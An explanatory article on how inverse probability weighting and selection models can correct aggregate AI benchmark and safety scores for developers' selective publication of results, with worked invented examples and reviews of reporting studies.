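# Correcting aggregate AI evaluation scores for selective publication by inverse probability weighting

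## Published scores as an incomplete sample

Inverse probability weighting (IPW) is a statistical method for estimating an average when some values are missing. It weights each observed value by one over the probability of observing a value of that kind, so a value with a one-in-three chance of being observed counts three times. AI companies run many of the tests on their own models and choose which results to publish, and the results they don't publish are the missing values. If they publish good results more often than bad ones, the average of the published results will be higher than the average of all results. IPW is one way to try to correct for this difference.

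### Scores and where they appear

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and its score is usually the percentage that a model gets right. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls one set of tasks an "evaluation", but notes that others call it a benchmark and use "evaluation" for the testing as a whole. The Network also distinguishes capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, from propensity evaluations, which measure how it is likely to behave.

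A model's score on a test can depend on the setting, such as the prompt or how much reasoning is allowed. From here on, "evaluation result" therefore means the score of one model on one test under one stated setting. A developer that tries five settings and reports only the best result has withheld four.

Safety evaluations also produce scores, and in some of them a lower score is better. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) summarises a test in which attackers hide instructions in the web pages and emails that a model reads. The chance that an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts was 7.1% for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, and 83.2% for its predecessor. A company concerned about its reputation would prefer to publish the lower score.

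Results reach the public mainly through release announcements and system cards. A release announcement is the press release or blog post that introduces a new model, often with a short table of benchmark scores. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examines the announcements of 2025 and describes the benchmarks in them as a curated subset, unlikely to reflect everything that a company tests internally. A system card is much longer. OpenAI describes its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) as a detailed report of its work to understand the model and mitigate its risks. Some developers still use the older term "model card" for similar documents.

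Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers seven areas in more than 200 pages, from cyberattack skills to model welfare. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in-house. It generally took rival models' scores from their developers' published results or from public leaderboards, so one company's choice of what to publish affects another company's comparison tables. Outside checks are rare. In the public record that *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes, only one party reported results for 98.2% of model and benchmark pairs.

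### Averages, indices and trend lines

The simplest aggregate is an average of scores, either across the tests run on one model or across many models and tests. It gives every published score equal weight and omits unpublished ones.

An index tries to do better by allowing for the difficulty of each test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI maintains. They model the score of a model on a benchmark as

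score = σ(a(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, a is a slope particular to the benchmark, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0% to 100%. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. A least-squares fit then finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that come closest to the scores available, which were 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Some came from Epoch's own tests under consistent conditions and the rest from outside sources. Anthropic reports a capability index of its own for its models, again one number from many tests.

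Ho and colleagues fitted a trend line to the models that had the highest estimated capability when they were released, and found that this frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The interval reflects the scatter of the points around the line but does not account for scores missing from the dataset.

### Score, publication and covariates

Statisticians describe an incomplete sample with three symbols. Y is the score. R, the publication indicator, is 1 if the developer published the result and 0 if it withheld it. (Some authors use 1 for missing instead.) X is the covariates, which are facts an outsider can see whether or not the score is public, such as the developer, the release date or the general strength of the model. The outsider sees Y and X for a published result, and at most X for a withheld one. The publication probability is the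 chance that R = 1, given Y and X.

Take 200 evaluation results, invented for the purpose, in which a high score is the favourable one. A hundred of them are scores of 80 and a hundred are scores of 40, so the true mean is 60. Developers publish a score of 80 with probability 0.9 and a score of 40 with probability 0.3. Leaving chance variation aside, 90 high scores and 30 low ones become public, and their mean is

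(90 × 80 + 30 × 40) / 120 = 70.

Half of the results belong to strong models and half to weak ones. The strong models have more of the high scores, but the publication rule is the same for both groups.

| Models | Scores of 80: obtained | published | Scores of 40: obtained | published | True mean | Published mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 70 | 63 | 30 | 9 | 68 | 75 |
| Weak | 30 | 27 | 70 | 21 | 52 | 62.5 |
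| All | 100 | 90 | 100 | 30 | 60 | 70 |

The excess of 10 points follows a general rule. Write π(Y) for the publication probability of a score Y. The published mean is then E[Y π(Y)] / E[π(Y)], where E denotes an average over all 200 results, and subtracting the true mean gives

published mean − true mean = Cov(Y, π(Y)) / E[π(Y)].

Here the scores lie 20 points above or below their mean, and the probabilities lie 0.3 above or below their average of 0.6. The higher scores always have the higher probability, so the covariance is 20 × 0.3 = 6, and the bias is 6 / 0.6 = 10 points. The bias does not depend on the number of results. With 200,000 results, the published mean would still be 70, and an ordinary confidence interval around it would be very narrow but centered 10 points too high.

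### Why a score is missing

How much harm missing data does depends on why it is missing. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (Mohan and Pearl, 2018) follows a classification that the statistician Donald Rubin introduced in 1976, and illustrates it with a school survey in which some pupils' body weights are missing.

Data are missing completely at random when the chance that a value is missing does not depend on any of the variables, as when pupils lose their questionnaires. In symbols, P(R = 1 | Y, X) is a constant. This rarely happens naturally in AI reporting, because companies do not choose what to publish at random, but analysts create such cases deliberately. Ho and colleagues tested whether their capability estimates predict the length of task that a model can complete. They fitted the relationship on a random sample of about 60% of the relevant models and held out the rest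 to check it, so only the random draw determined which models' data the fit lacked. If developers published a random 60% of the 200 invented results, about 60 high and 60 low scores would appear, with a mean of about 60 and no bias.

Data are missing at random when the gaps depend on what the analyst can see and, once that is taken into account, on nothing else: P(R = 1 | Y, X) = P(R = 1 | X). In the school, rebellious teenagers refuse to report their weight, but the school knows everyone's age. The name misleads, since the gaps may follow a strong pattern. Anthropic supplies a case that comes close. It tested Claude Haiku 5.5 for dangerous chemical and biological knowledge with automated tests only, without the additional tests with human experts and participants, because the model was not at the frontier. The reason for the gap is public, and if nothing about the likely outcome entered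 the decision beyond the model's known standing, the missing expert-test scores are missing at random. (They are also scores that nobody ever obtained, a complication that matters for the choice of target below.)

Gaps of this kind can distort an average, but an analyst can correct it. Suppose that strong and weak models form two equally large groups, with mean scores of 68 and 52, so the overall mean is 60. If developers published 90% of the strong models' results and 30% of the weak models', whatever the scores, the published mean would be 64. The published scores would still be a fair sample within each group, so an analyst who knew that the groups were equally large could average the two group means and recover 60.

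Scores are missing not at random when the gaps still depend on unseen values after the analyst has accounted for all the observed data. In a survey of pupils, this happens when obese pupils are reluctant to reveal their weight. In AI, it happens when a developer runs a coding benchmark, finds that its model trails a competitor's, and leaves the benchmark out of the announcement. Baack and colleagues think that companies highlight benchmarks with competitive positioning in mind, but they inferred this from what companies chose to show and had no discarded scores to examine. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological safety tests, lists selective testing or disclosure among the problems of current practice.

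The coding benchmark is also a case of self-censoring, in which the value of Y itself affects R. Chen, Malinsky and Bhattacharya (2023), in *Causal Inference With Outcome-Dependent Missingness And Self-Censoring*, define it as an outcome determining its own missingness, and *Design-Based Causal Inference with Missing Outcomes* (2023) also calls it "outcome-dependent missingness". The standard examples involve people withholding information, such as the smokers in Li, Miao and colleagues' *A self-censoring model for multivariate nonignorable nonmonotone missing data* (2022) who leave their habit off an insurance application.

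Self-censoring is a narrower condition than missing not at random. Suppose a developer withholds a model's coding score because the model's score on a hacking test was alarming, and withholds the hacking score too. The coding score is then missing because of an unseen value other than its own. Li and colleagues formalize this distinction for several outcomes at once. In their model, the publication of each outcome may depend on its own value, on the covariates and on whether the other outcomes are published, but not on the other outcomes' values. Other statisticians have studied the reverse assumption, under which the publication of an outcome may depend directly on anything except its own value.

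The 200 results are a pure case of self-censoring, and the correction that worked for data missing at random removes only 1.25 of the 10 points of bias. Averaging the published means of the strong and weak models, 75 and 62.5, gives 68.75. The rest of the bias remains because low scores are under-represented within each group, and grouping models by strength does not correct for that.

### Three targets

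Whether 70 is the wrong answer depends on what the reader wanted to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, makes a similar point about a single benchmark. It distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions, and shows that the two require different calculations of uncertainty. The same distinction applies to an average across benchmarks, which can describe either the benchmarks it includes or a wider set of similar benchmarks.

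One possible target is the mean score over all the tests that developers ran, whether or not they published the results. In the example, this mean is 60. Every score in it exists, and someone at the company that ran the test could look it up.

A more ambitious target is the mean over all pairs of a model and a test, including pairs that nobody has tried. The dataset of Ho and colleagues covers 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which gives 6,802 possible pairs, but its 1,324 scores fill fewer than a fifth of them. A missing score looks the same whether a developer withheld it or never ran the test. These are different decisions, and a correction for selective publication deals only with withholding. If the 200 invented results had left out another 100 pairs, untried because everyone expected failure, and each would have scored 40, the mean over all 300 pairs would be 53.3. A perfect correction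 for selective publication would still return 60.

The remaining target is the highest score that any model has reached, which is what people usually mean by the state of the art. Withholding low scores does not change it. In the example, the published and true maximums are both 80, although the published mean is off by 10 points. The maximum would still be 80 even if a developer withheld every score of 40.

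Withholding even one high score can distort the maximum while barely changing the mean. Suppose one of the hundred scores of 80 were a 95 instead, and developers published every score except that one. The true mean would be 60.1 and the published mean 59.9, but the true maximum would be 95 and the published maximum 80. Withholding high scores on a larger scale would also lower the published mean. If the two publication probabilities were swapped, for example, the published mean would be 50.

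High scores also drop out of reports for reasons other than secrecy. In its system card for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI reports safety results on conversations built around cases its existing models still handled imperfectly, because its earlier tests had become "relatively saturated", meaning that models scored too near the top for the tests to show progress. OpenAI gives the same reason in the August update to its GPT-5.6 card. A reader who tracked the average reported score over the years would see it fall when the tests changed, for reasons unrelated to the models' behaviour. If OpenAI still runs the older tests, their high scores are withheld results, but if it has stopped, those tests should be classed with the ones that nobody ran.

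A frontier trend line has only part of the protection that a maximum has against selective publication. The line of Ho and colleagues ignores weak models, so it would barely change if developers hid them. But each frontier model's capability is estimated from several scores, and the estimate rises if developers leave out the benchmarks on which the model did worse than its general level would predict. This also raises the model's point on the line. Leaving out a benchmark that is merely hard need not distort the estimate, since the formula allows for difficulty.

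IPW aims to estimate the mean over all the tests that developers ran. Anyone who knew the publication probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 could weight each published score by one over its probability and correct the mean from 70 to 60. Outsiders have only the 120 published scores, and they cannot count on being able to work out the probabilities from those. *Response to Discussions of "Causal and Counterfactual Views of Missing Data Models"* (2025) repeats the finding that models with self-censoring are never nonparametrically identified, meaning that without further assumptions the observable data fit more than one answer. It also credits the statisticians Luo and Geng with showing that auxiliary measurements can restore a single answer in some cases where the outcome takes two values, as it does in the example. When can published AI results be reweighted to give the target mean, and what would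 an outsider have to know about the decision to publish?

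## What developers publish and what they leave out

To estimate the probability that developers publish a result with a given score, an outsider would have to divide the number of such results they published by the number they obtained. Researchers made several large counts of AI reporting in 2025 and 2026, but they could count only what was public, so their work helps much more with the number published than with the number obtained.

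### Capability results

Baack and colleagues recorded by hand every benchmark mentioned in the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Of the 139 releases, 27 highlighted no benchmark. The others highlighted 231 different benchmarks, with little overlap: 146 (63.2%) were each used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. The most popular, a set of competition mathematics problems called AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements analysed, and the fifteenth most popular appeared in 16%.

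This pattern is consistent with each company picking the tests on which its model did best, but it has other possible causes. Because 28.1% of the benchmarks came out during 2025, models released early in the year could not have had scores on many of them at launch. The dataset also mixes models that produce text, images, audio and video, and a coding test does not apply to a video generator. Developers wrote or helped write 36 of the benchmarks, and their rivals may have had little reason to adopt them. The researchers deliberately left out model cards and technical papers, so a score missing from an announcement may be in a system card that the company published the same day.

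*Evaluation Cards* draws on a wider record that includes leaderboards and outside testers. The record holds about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. These results cover 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, or about 1.4% of the possible pairs, and most of the missing pairs are surely tests that nobody ran. For 96.5% of the results, the record lacks at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. On 180 pairs that both a developer and an outsider had reported, the outsiders' entries included 16.6% of these details on average and the developers' entries included none. Readers therefore often cannot tell exactly which result they are looking at, let alone how many others the developer obtained.

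Ho and colleagues came closer to testing for selective reporting directly, by checking whether the same models look better on benchmarks that large developers report than on ones they don't. They split benchmarks created in 2024 or later into nine on which at least one of eight large developers had published a score for its own model and ten on which none had. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported group, while the frontier rises by about 0.55 units a year. Random splits of the benchmarks often gave gaps as large, with p-values from 0.1 to 0.37 depending on the benchmark used to fix the scale.

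This is some evidence against a strong tendency to report flattering benchmarks or to train models specifically for the reported ones, either of which would produce the same gap. With 19 benchmarks, though, the test could easily miss a moderate effect. It also could not detect the most obvious kind of self-censoring, such as a developer leaving a well-known coding benchmark out of one announcement because that particular model did badly. The benchmark would still count as reported because some developer has published a score on it, so the omission would not affect the comparison.

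### Safety and social-impact results

None of the 231 benchmarks in the 2025 announcements tested safety or bias. Developers usually put such results in system cards, which Baack and colleagues did not examine, but counts that include system cards also find large gaps. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field by Stanford University's HAI institute, found that almost all leading developers report capability benchmarks but that reporting on "responsible AI" benchmarks remains sparse. According to the trade publication AI News, most entries in the survey's table of safety and responsible AI benchmarks are empty, and only one model, Claude Opus 4.5, has results on more than two of them. The table covers only the benchmarks its compilers chose to track, so a developer that relies on in-house safety tests will leave many cells blank however much it publishes.

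In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) looked for any evaluation in seven areas, including bias, privacy, harmful content and environmental costs. They read 186 reports that developers issued when releasing a model and 183 later sources, most of them by outsiders. In each area they gave a report 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for a result with enough detail to understand it. Developers' own reports averaged 0.72, and outsiders' evaluations averaged 2.62.

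Part of that gap probably comes from how the researchers gathered their sources. They searched for outside papers and leaderboards that evaluated models in these areas, so an outside source generally entered the dataset because it had something to report, while developers' release reports were included either way. The trend within single companies is harder to explain this way. Meta scored 3 for its reporting on bias with its OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models, then 0 or 1 for every release from Llama 3 to Llama 4. Meta evidently knew how to run and report such tests. But the scale measures how much detail a report gives, not whether the result was good, so readers can't tell from a fall from 3 to 1 whether the later models did worse, or whether Meta tested them at all.

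The researchers also interviewed ten people, most of them at companies and non-profits that build or evaluate models. One, who works for a company, said companies report nothing about their environmental impact because they "don't want to make themselves look bad". Another said that bias is not a priority and that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". These remarks are the best direct evidence of a reputational motive, but they don't establish how often that motive determines what developers publish, and the researchers meant the interviews to give context, not representative statistics. Also, a company that reports nothing about its emissions, whatever they are, is not self-censoring in the strict sense, because its decision doesn't depend on the value.

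For chemical and biological risks, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared the STREAM standard with three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of 23 criteria, 16 were fully or partly met by at least one report, but any single evaluation usually met far fewer. The best-documented test in the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, and the best-documented test in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. No report gave a sample question, a full account of how the testers got the best performance out of the model, or a concrete statement of what result would overturn the company's conclusion.

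Missing details can change how readers interpret a score. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, the model was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the other three, though the experts had taken a harder version of one of them. A study like this starts from tests that a company chose to report, so it can reveal missing context but not missing tests. The researchers also picked comparatively detailed reports, so their findings reflect the industry's better reporting. Some other companies had issued no report for their flagship models, or had included too little about these tests to allow a comparison.

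Outsiders who run a test may also need the developer's permission to publish what they find. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades 12 companies' policies for handling catastrophic risks against 65 criteria. The companies scored between 0% and 77% on sharing their own evaluation results, but all 12 scored 0% on allowing outside evaluators to write their reports independently and publish them without suppression. A score of 0% means that the policy contains no such promise, not that the company has suppressed a report. A company can also promise more in an agreement with a particular evaluator, as some have with the embedded evaluators discussed below. Still, an analyst cannot assume that outside results are published regardless of the developer's wishes.

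### Whether the published scores are accurate

Inverse probability weighting can correct for scores that developers withhold, but not for published scores that are wrong or mislabelled. It changes only how much each published score counts, so errors in the scores themselves carry over into the aggregate.

Epoch AI compared publicly reported scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, with scores from its own runs. It did this for the best model it had tested from each of eight developers.

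| Model | Reported score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Difference | Standard error of Epoch's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
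| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

Six of the eight reported scores are higher than Epoch's, but the average difference is only 0.7 points, and none of the differences is statistically significant. This is reassuring, but the check is limited. Given the standard errors, a gap for any one model would have had to reach about 4 to 6 points to be significant. The check also covers only one benchmark, which is very widely used, so a company that inflated its score would run a high risk of exposure.

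Scores on other benchmarks may be less reliable. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) recounts that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. If so, each score may have been correct for some model, but readers would have wrongly assumed that all the scores described the same one. Epoch's rerun of one Llama 4 model on GPQA Diamond gave the largest excess in the table, but it was only one standard error, and a check on one benchmark cannot detect a switch of models between benchmarks.

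The co-chairs of the Stanford HAI survey write that independent testing "does not always confirm what developers report". The larger record in *Evaluation Cards* partly supports them. Scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 94 of the 181 cases where different organizations reported the same metric for the same model. However, the threshold does not account for chance variation, and the organizations often used different settings, so two honest testers could easily disagree by that much.

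The choice of setting threatens weighting more than outright error does. *One prompt is not enough* (Kostiuk and Enevoldsen, 2026) tests six embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that software can search or sort it. Many embedding models take a short written instruction along with the text, and the public leaderboard reports one score per task, using a single instruction. The researchers had other AI models write about 40 reasonable instructions for each of 11 datasets, then ran the six models with all of them. For most of the models, the reported scores tended to be above the median score across these instructions. Some were well below it, including those of the BGE family of models on sorting tweets by sentiment.

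Kostiuk and Enevoldsen stress that this need not be deliberate. A developer who tries several instructions and reports the one that worked best in development will tend to overstate the typical score, and trying even a small set can raise the score by up to 10 percentage points. A model may also simply work best with the instruction its makers designed for it. The models had at most 0.6 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may not carry over to large chatbots. But large models' scores also depend on how the test is set up. OpenAI's report on o3 used a version of a virology test with one correct answer per question, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. The test's makers later recommended a harder version, in which the model must find all the correct answers, and when they ran it, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that scores on the easier version may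 have reached their ceiling. OpenAI's figures were accurate for the version it ran, but they didn't show o3's improvement in a dangerous skill.

Suppose, in the invented example, that every published score came from a favourable prompt and was 3 points above the model's typical score on that test. An analyst who knew the publication probabilities exactly would let the 90 high scores stand for 100 and the 30 low scores stand for 100, and would get

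(100 × 83 + 100 × 43) / 200 = 63.

The typical mean is 60. The weights have removed the effect of withholding whole tests, but the 3 points remain because they are in every published score. An analyst could instead treat each prompt as a separate result and the unreported ones as withheld. This fits the definition of an evaluation result, but the analyst must know how many prompts the developer tried and how it chose between them. Companies that privately test many variants of a model before releasing one create the same problem on a larger scale.

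### What a blank cell can mean

Nearly all of this evidence consists of filled and empty cells in a table of models and tests. A cell may be empty because the developer never ran the test, or because it published the score elsewhere or later. Of the entries that Reuel and colleagues collected from developers, 13% appeared only after the model's release, and OpenAI published its fairness results for GPT-3.5 a year and a half after releasing the model. The developer may also have the score and be withholding it, which is self-censoring only if the score itself is the reason.

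The correct average depends on whether developers withheld the missing scores or never ran the tests. In the example, an outsider who knew of all 200 combinations of a model and a test would see 120 scores and 80 blanks. If developers ran all 200 tests and withheld 10 high scores and 70 low ones, the target mean is 60. If they never ran the 80 missing tests, the target mean is 70, which is already the mean of the published scores. The public table is identical in both cases, so an analyst who assumed that every blank was a withheld low score would wrongly adjust the average in the second case.

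Many results are probably missing because nobody ran the tests. Good tests take time and money, and for some subjects they hardly exist. Interviewees told Reuel and colleagues that there were too few research staff and that designing new evaluation methods was "incredibly time consuming". One said that companies often run social-impact evaluations only if they help to sell the product, affect business metrics or are legally required. If so, a company with no legal or commercial reason to test for bias often has no bad result to hide, because it never ran the test.

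Developers also stop reporting some tests because they have become too easy, as OpenAI did with its earlier safety tests. In the 2025 announcements, MMLU, a general-knowledge test from 2020, was the sixth most popular benchmark for models whose weights anyone can download, but only the 35th for closed models. This is most likely because the strongest closed models had little room left to improve on it, so the missing scores were probably high.

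Developers also withhold information for security reasons. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out that detailed evaluation transcripts might reveal hazardous information, and developers also worry that published test questions will end up in the training data of later models. These concerns explain missing transcripts and sample questions better than missing scores, since a percentage alone is of little use to someone trying to make a weapon. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) notes that developers increasingly share information privately, so an unpublished score may still have reached a regulator.

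Withholding a result because of its score biases the public average, even when the reason is respectable. If a company withholds an alarming result on a bioweapons test to avoid advertising what its model can do, the average makes models look less dangerous than they are. A company that drops a test purely to save money may be careless about safety, but its decision need not bias the average of the tests it did run.

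Third parties sometimes report scores that developers leave out. Mistral had not reported a GPQA score for Mistral Large 2407, so Epoch used a third party's figure, which Mistral endorsed. At 48.6%, it was the lowest of the eight scores by more than 20 points. The only developer that had not published its score therefore had the weakest result, as would be expected under self-censoring. But this is a single case, the model was also older than most of the others, and it is unclear whether Mistral had run the test before the third party did.

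To estimate a publication probability from such cases, someone would need a list of the tests that developers ran, ideally made before the results were known. *Evaluation Cards* has a field for linking to this kind of advance registration, but the field is empty for all 635 benchmarks.

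## How weighting works and why published scores do not reveal the weights

Suppose outsiders had such a list and could count how often a result with a given score becomes public. The correction would then be simple arithmetic based on those frequencies.

### Weighting by known probabilities

The publication probability, π(Y, X), is conditional on both the score Y and the covariates X. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2016) call this the "extended propensity score" in *Semiparametric Estimation with Data Missing Not at Random Using an Instrumental Variable*. Most weighting methods use the ordinary propensity score, which is the probability of publication given the covariates alone.

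The method rests on one identity:

E[RY / π(Y, X)] = E[Y].

On the left, each published result contributes its score divided by its publication probability, and each withheld result contributes zero, because R is then 0. To see why the average comes out right, take all the results that share one score y and one set of covariates x. Developers publish a fraction π(y, x) of them. Each of those contributes y / π(y, x) and the others contribute nothing, so the group's average contribution is π(y, x) × y / π(y, x) = y. Averaging over all the groups gives the target mean. In symbols,

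E[RY / π(Y, X)] = E[ E[R | Y, X] × Y / π(Y, X) ] = E[ π(Y, X) × Y / π(Y, X) ] = E[Y].

The last step cancels π against itself, which requires positivity, meaning that π is above zero for every score that occurs. If developers never publish a particular score, its π is zero, so the division is undefined and no published result can represent the missing ones. *On Doubly Robust Estimation with Nonignorable Missing Data Using Instrumental Variables* (Sun, Miao and Wickramarachchi, 2023) assumes slightly more, that π always exceeds some fixed positive number, which also keeps the variance of the estimate finite.

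The derivation does not assume that publication is unrelated to the score, so weighting can correct for self-censoring as long as the probability in the denominator is conditional on the score.

In the example, each published score of 80 gets a weight of 1/0.9, or about 1.11, and each published score of 40 gets a weight of 1/0.3, or about 3.33. The weighted total is 90 × 80/0.9 + 30 × 40/0.3 = 12,000, and dividing it by 200 gives 60.

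### Two ways to divide

The 200 in that calculation can come from either of two places. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator divides the weighted total by the number of tests that developers ran. The Hájek estimator divides it by the sum of the weights:

Horvitz-Thompson: (sum of weight × score) / (number of tests run)

Hájek: (sum of weight × score) / (sum of weights).

Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues (2026), in *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation*, point out that the two agree when the weights sum to the population size. Here the weights sum to 90/0.9 + 30/0.3 = 200, which is the population size.

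Only the Horvitz-Thompson version needs the count of tests run. The Hájek version also requires less knowledge of the probabilities, because any factor common to all of them cancels. An analyst who wrongly believed that the probabilities were 0.6 and 0.2 would get weights that sum to 300 and a weighted total of 18,000, and the Hájek estimate would still be 60. It depends on the probabilities only through the selection ratio, meaning how many times likelier a favourable result is to be published than an unfavourable one, and this ratio is 3 for both the true and the wrong probabilities. With the same wrong probabilities, the Horvitz-Thompson estimate would be 18,000 / 200 = 90, which is higher than any score in the data. An analyst who knows the count can at least detect the mistake, because the weights should sum to about 200.

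The two versions also react differently to chance. Suppose developers happened to publish 33 low scores instead of 30. The low scores would then stand for 110 results, and the Horvitz-Thompson estimate would be (8,000 + 4,400) / 200 = 62. The three extra low scores raise this estimate because they add to the total while the divisor stays at 200. The Hájek divisor rises to 210, so that estimate correctly falls, to 59.0. If developers decide on each of the 200 results independently, the standard error is about 3.3 points for Horvitz-Thompson and about 1.6 for Hájek. *Worth Weighting?*, a 2017 paper, describes the Horvitz-Thompson estimator as unbiased but highly variable, and the Hájek estimator as slightly biased but often closer to the truth, with a bias that shrinks as the expected sample grows. Outsiders rarely know how many tests AI developers ran, which Horvitz-Thompson requires, so they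 usually have to use Hájek for published scores.

### Many publication rules fit the same scores

Now drop the assumption that the analyst knows the probabilities, but let the analyst keep the count of 200 tests. Call the two publication probabilities p1 for a high score and p0 for a low one. The 90 published high scores stand for 90/p1 results and the 30 low ones for 30/p0, so the probabilities must satisfy

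90/p1 + 30/p0 = 200.

This is one equation with two unknowns, and a whole curve of pairs solves it.

| p1 (score of 80) | p0 (score of 40) | High scores obtained | Low scores obtained | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 90 | 110 | 58 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| 0.75 | 0.375 | 120 | 80 | 64 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 150 | 50 | 70 |
| 0.53 | 1 | 170 | 30 | 74 |

Every row would produce the same 120 published scores. The mean is 58 if developers published every high score, so that all 80 withheld results are low, and 74 if all 80 are high. An analyst who assumes that a high score is at least as likely to be published as a low one can rule out every row after the fourth, which leaves a range from 58 to 70. That range includes both the true mean of 60 and the uncorrected mean of 70.

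More data of the same kind would neither narrow the range nor reduce the bias. An analyst who didn't know the count could not rule out any mean between 40 and 80, since developers could have withheld any number of results of either kind.

Counting unknowns also shows that published scores do not reveal the weights. *Distribution Regression with Sample Selection* (2018) describes the problem in its own setting, where two observable probabilities have to determine three parameters. In the example, the two observable quantities are the share of results published (60%) and the share of published results that are high (75%), while the three unknowns are p1, p0 and the share of all results that are high.

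Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) proved in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* that the observed data alone cannot show whether self-censoring is occurring. They take any fitted model in which values are missing not at random, keep the part that describes the observed data, and replace its predictions for the missing values with those that hold under missing at random. The fit stays exactly the same because the replaced part concerns only missing values. In the example, the rule with publication probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 has a counterpart in which every result has a publication probability of 0.6. Both fit perfectly, but the first implies that the 80 withheld results average 45 and the second that they average 70. Researchers do test one kind of missingness against the other, but as Molenberghs and colleagues stress, the outcome depends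 on accepting the family of models that the test uses.

Volunteer surveys have the same problem. The sample does not show how strongly people's answers correlate with whether they take part, and even a tiny correlation can make estimates for a large population much less accurate. Kawano and colleagues repeat an example by the statistician Xiao-Li Meng in which 3 million volunteers out of 300 million people, with a correlation of only 0.005, give an estimate about as accurate as one from a random sample of 400.

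### The Heckman selection model

Economists met this problem in data on wages, which exist only for people who have jobs. James Heckman's answer, developed in the 1970s, was to model the selection and the outcome together. Applied to AI scores, it has two equations:

publication: R = 1 if a(W) + u > 0, and R = 0 otherwise

score: Y = f(X) + ε, visible only if R = 1.

Here a(W) summarises everything observable that affects the chance of publication, and f(X) is the score expected from the covariates. The errors u and ε represent what the analyst cannot observe. Heckman assumed that they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. If ρ is positive, results that are better than expected are more likely to be published.

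The average published score is then

f(X) + ρσλ(a), with λ(a) = φ(a)/Φ(a),

where σ is the standard deviation of ε, and φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. The last term is the selection bias. The ratio λ, known as the inverse Mills ratio, is large when publication was unlikely, because a result that reached the public against the odds probably had something unusual in its favour. Suppose that ρσ is 10 points. Where the covariates give a 95% chance of publication, published scores are on average about 1 point too high. Where the chance is 50% they are 8 points too high, and where it is 5% they are about 21 points too high.

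An analyst can fit the model in two steps. The first estimates the chance of publication from W, using both published and withheld results. The second regresses the published scores on X and the estimated λ, so that the estimate of f(X) no longer includes the bias. The analyst can also fit both equations at once by maximum likelihood. Both methods require knowing which results developers withheld and the covariates for those results, but not their scores. Treating a blank cell as a withheld result when nobody ran the test would distort the first step.

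The model also implies a publication probability given the score itself,

Φ( (a(W) + ρ(Y − f(X))/σ) / √(1 − ρ²) ),

which is just what inverse probability weighting requires. So Heckman's model and weighting are not rivals here. The model supplies weights, at the price of assuming the shape of the errors.

The correction depends heavily on that assumption when W and X contain the same variables. Only the curvature of λ then separates the bias term from the ordinary effect of the covariates, and that curvature is slight over much of λ's range. Kim and Lee (2025), in *Point-identifying semiparametric sample selection models with no excluded variable*, note that Heckman's estimators can perform poorly here. They offer a method that drops the normal distribution and needs no extra variable, provided that at least one covariate is continuous and that publication depends on the covariates in a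 suitably nonlinear way. But their method recovers only the slopes, meaning how the score changes with each covariate. It cannot separate the selection bias from the intercept, which sets the overall level of the scores and is therefore needed to estimate a target mean.

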